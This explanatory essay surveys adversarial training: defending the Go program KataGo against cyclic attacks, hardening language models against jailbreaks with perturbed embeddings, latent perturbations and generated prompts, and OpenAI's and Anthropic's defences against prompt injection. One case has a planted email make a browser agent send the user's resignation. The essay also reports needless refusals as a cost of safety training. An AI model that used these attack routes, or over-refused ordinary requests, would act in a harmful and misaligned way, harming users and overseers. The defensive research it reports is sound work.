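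In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and the second cyclic attack. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games, and the second cyclic attacker's at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older cyclic attacker to the May version, producing the third cyclic attacker in the table. This took 293 GPU-days (days of work on one V100 graphics processor), compared with 1,098 to adapt the same older attacker to the December version. They attribute the difference to a slower training schedule and bad luck in the earlier run, but the extra defensive training clearly hadn't made a new attack require a large amount of compute.

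### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The hand-made positions covered only attacks that people already knew about. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran nine rounds of training, alternating between a defender and an attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Once the defender's win rate stopped rising, the attacker trained against the new defender.

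Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on. The final defender also beat all the earlier attackers, probably in part because its training data still included games from every round. But it had become somewhat weaker at ordinary play than the original network, which won 66% of games against it with 4,096 visits each.

The attacker from the ninth round, which trained longer than the others, won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training used 26% as much computation as the defender's.

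Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The new attacker never played the defenders from the first eight rounds, but it still discovered a form of the cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computation. The defender had been winning about 97% of games at 300 visits against the last attacker it trained on, so the training record understated the worst-case loss rate by nearly 80 percentage points.

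At 4,096 visits, the fresh attacker won only 4% of games. Another new attacker, which started from the fully trained original adversary, won 91% at 512 visits but also failed when the defender searched much more. Iterated training therefore gave some protection to a defender with time to search.

All nine rounds produced cyclic attacks. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, but people find these differences subtle and the attacks about equally easy to stop. An amateur can make the right defensive moves virtually every time.

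### Changing the network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer suggested that such networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans at 32,768 visits.

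The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. An adapted version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Adapting it took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer, so this attack required far more compute relative to its target's training than the attacks on KataGo did.

Other researchers combined the two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) and tested the hybrids against the cyclic adversary. According to Tseng and colleagues, a hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of cyclic positions, but was still vulnerable. They now suspect that self-play training causes the vulnerability, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits a mistake all the copies share.

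### Perturbing a language model's word vectors

A language model accepts any text as input. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Searching for jailbreaks during training is slow because text is discrete, so the search can't follow a gradient smoothly from one text to the next.

Continuous adversarial training avoids this problem by attacking the numbers inside the model. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding vector. For a harmful request with vectors E(x), the adversary uses PGD to find a perturbation δ that makes a chosen harmful reply h as likely as possible. Each vector may move by at most ε in straight-line distance. The trainer then lowers

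log p(h | E(x) + δ) − log p(s | E(x) + δ)

where s is a safe reply, such as a refusal. If the perturbation makes the harmful reply four times as likely as the safe one, this quantity is log 4, or about 1.39. Training pushes it below zero, where the safe reply is more likely. A second term, computed on ordinary requests, is meant to keep the model useful.

Developers also apply the bounded method to word vectors instead of pixels. The perturbed vectors usually match no real words, so the adversary never produces a prompt. Developers hope that a model trained this way will also refuse when someone rewrites the whole request.

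Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why the protection might transfer. They study a linear transformer, a simplified version of the networks in language models. Its prompt contains worked examples of a regression problem followed by a new question. During training, the adversary perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. During testing, it alters the last few examples before the model embeds them. Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the model's error under this test attack, and the limit falls as ε grows.

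The result also depends on how much the embedding stretches or shrinks distances. A training radius of 1 covers changes of up to 0.5 in the original input if the embedding doubles every distance, and up to 2 if it halves them. Fu and Wang's limit is lowest when the embedding doesn't stretch or shrink any direction too much. They added a penalty that evens out the stretching, which improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in tests on six language models and six attacks.

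The theorem makes some transfer plausible, but its inputs are numbers, which can change by small amounts. Translating a request changes nearly every token and often the number of tokens, so the theory gives little reason to expect protection against translated requests.

### What the perturbations miss

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested how well the protection transfers. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model, continuous training cut the success rate of a gradient-guided text attack from 39% to 4%, and of an attack using random variations from 99% to 0%. But a third attack, in which a second language model wrote natural-sounding prompts to fit a given harmful reply, still succeeded on 88% of requests.

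Hu and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. An adversary may fail to find the worst perturbation near a training prompt, and the training prompts may be far from the ones people write. More PGD steps help only with the first. To reduce the second, they used a text generator that can produce prompts likely to elicit a given harmful reply. They generated 1,000 prompts per reply, kept the 16 most effective, and ran continuous adversarial training on those. They set ε to infinity, so only the number of attack steps limited the perturbation.

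In the table, an attack counts as successful on a request if any of five methods works. The "answered" columns show the score on XSTest, which measures whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: attacks succeed | Llama 3 8B: answered | Qwen2.5 14B: attacks succeed | Qwen2.5 14B: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 66.0% | 100% | 74.8% |
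| Continuous | 88% | 46.4% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Continuous and text attacks | 77% | 45.6% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Generated prompts only | 88% | 53.6% | – | – |
| Generated prompts and continuous | 36% | 46.4% | 18% | 46.4% |

Training on both generated prompts and perturbations made models much more robust than training on either alone. Models trained on generated prompts without perturbations resisted the prompt-writing attack fairly well but failed against random variations. The loss in usefulness came from needless refusals. General-knowledge scores hardly changed for Llama and fell by less than two points for Qwen.

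The improvement is probably smaller against unfamiliar attacks. The prompt-writing attack, which caused most of the other models' failures, uses the same method that generated the new training prompts. The harmful requests in the test came from a different collection, so the model hadn't memorised them, but unlike the other models, it had trained against that kind of attack.

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) keep the existing perturbations but weight each example in proportion to e^(loss/τ), adjusting τ during training. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, a τ of 1 gives the harder one 88% of the weight, and a τ of 10 gives it 55%. With one form of continuous training, the weighting lowered the average success rate of four attacks on Mistral 7B from 44.1% to 20.6%.

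On Llama 3 8B, one version reduced the success rate to zero, but the model then passed only 65% of a test of 40 simple, harmless queries. The robustness tests were also small, with 40 harmful requests. Reweighting prevents easy examples from obscuring hard ones in the average, but it can't give weight to an input the adversary never found.

### Making the adversary more varied

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of a layer inside the model instead of the word vectors. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that most of these adversaries are too narrow. These adversaries push the model towards one fixed harmful reply or just suppress its tendency to refuse, so the model mostly learns not to comply outright with harmful requests.

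Their adversary searches for 512 perturbations at once, without a target reply, and scores them by the changes they cause in a later layer. The score is higher if each perturbation has a strong, similar effect across prompts and if different perturbations have different effects. For example, two perturbations that each cause a change of size 1 score 1.41 together if the changes are identical, and 2 if they are at right angles. Some of the resulting perturbations led to role-play, some to code and some to other languages, although nobody specified a style of reply.

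Chen and colleagues tested the trained models with seven attacks and scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 100. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average score was 29.4 without adversarial training, 8.7 with the best earlier method and 4.1 with theirs. The largest difference between their method and the earlier ones was on an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. That attack scored 23.3 on the original model, between 18.9 and 20.2 on models trained with the four earlier methods, and 6.3 on the new one. Hu and colleagues' training on generated prompts, one of the four earlier methods, scored 19.4, so varying the wording of prompts had evidently done little to prepare the model for requests disguised as code.

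The new training raised the rate of needless refusals from 5.6% to 12.5%, while the earlier methods raised it to between 15.4% and 21.5%. On Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 10.0% to 19.5%.

To test whether variety was responsible, Chen and colleagues trained one model with all 512 perturbations and another with the 64 most dissimilar. The two models were about equally robust, so most of the 512 perturbations were redundant. Both did better than a model trained with a single targeted perturbation, but Chen and colleagues didn't test 64 similar perturbations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more than one. They also concede that adding perturbations to a layer's activity explores only behaviour close to what the model already does.

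### Training on complete prompts

Developers with more computing power can train an adversary to write whole prompts. OpenAI has done this for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an adversary that attacks a browser agent, a model that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. The adversary tries an injection in a simulator, gets back the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before submitting it.

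In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker also found strategies that human testers had missed, and OpenAI retrained the agent on the successful attacks. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to make attacks more difficult and costly.

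OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger version of this approach. The company trained an attacking model, GPT‑Red, together with a varied group of defending models. GPT‑Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could succeed by refusing to do anything. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's injections to train GPT‑5.6, a model for public release.

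GPT‑Red also attacked the older GPT‑5.1 in a set of scenarios outside its training and succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT‑5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct injections. An earlier version of GPT‑Red had discovered a kind of attack that succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT‑5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

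The 0.05% figure comes from new scenarios, but the attacker was one whose injections GPT‑5.6 had trained on. In Go, a defender with a similarly good record against familiar attackers lost most of its games to a new one. OpenAI doesn't report a test with an attacker newly trained against GPT‑5.6, so the size of any remaining gap is unknown. The rate is also an average over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 39%.

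Anthropic uses separate classifiers to check a model's inputs and outputs. A language model generates their training examples from written rules that, for instance, allow help with chemistry homework but not with making illegal drugs. These examples cover a subject broadly, whereas an adversary would search for the current classifier's worst mistakes. Anthropic reports that the first generation of classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

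Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version was similarly robust on generated tests and increased refusals by only 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

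Human testers who adapt to the system are closer to a fresh adversary than a fixed set of attacks is. However, the criterion was hard for the attackers to meet, since a method that worked on seven of the eight questions would have counted as a failure.

### Whether more variety would be enough

These results may mean that the training adversaries were too few and too similar. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if researchers can find faster ways to produce them. Hu and colleagues' results also fit this reading. When they increased the number of generated prompts per harmful reply from 1 to 16, the success rate of the prompt-writing attack fell from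 54% to 22%.

The prompts also had to be effective. In a separate comparison, training on the 16 most effective of 1,000 generated prompts gave 78% robustness, while training on the 16 least effective gave 39%. Training on just one effective prompt per reply gave 46%.

Adversarial training also increased the compute needed for some attacks, mainly when the defender could search extensively. The original cyclic adversary needed 2,223 GPU-days of training to win 97% of games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. After nine rounds of defence, a new attacker trained for 7,337 GPU-days won 59% at the same number of visits. At 256 visits, however, the new attacker won over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the undefended program.

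The other interpretation is that the defences don't generalise between attacks that people recognise as the same. A person who understands the cyclic attack can stop every version of it, whereas KataGo trained on examples for over a year and still lost to a ring of a different shape. Hu and colleagues describe a similar weakness in language models, which may refuse a request but answer the same request in another language or in the past tense. If training on an attack protects only against a narrow range of variations, full protection could require training on impractically many attacks.

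The Go results favour this second reading, because the successful attacks were mostly variations on one idea that the defenders had already seen many times. But nine rounds are too few to rule out the first reading. Three of the nine attackers did poorly against their defenders at 16 visits or more. The ninth attacker later beat those same defenders, so the earlier searches had probably got stuck rather than run out of attacks to find.

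A better test would be to train several new attackers after each round, each with the same computing budget. If training on more varied attacks is enough, the attackers should succeed less often as the collection of attacks grows. If they keep succeeding with slight variations, the defender needs a different way of learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of opponents instead of copies of the defender, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning to beat it.
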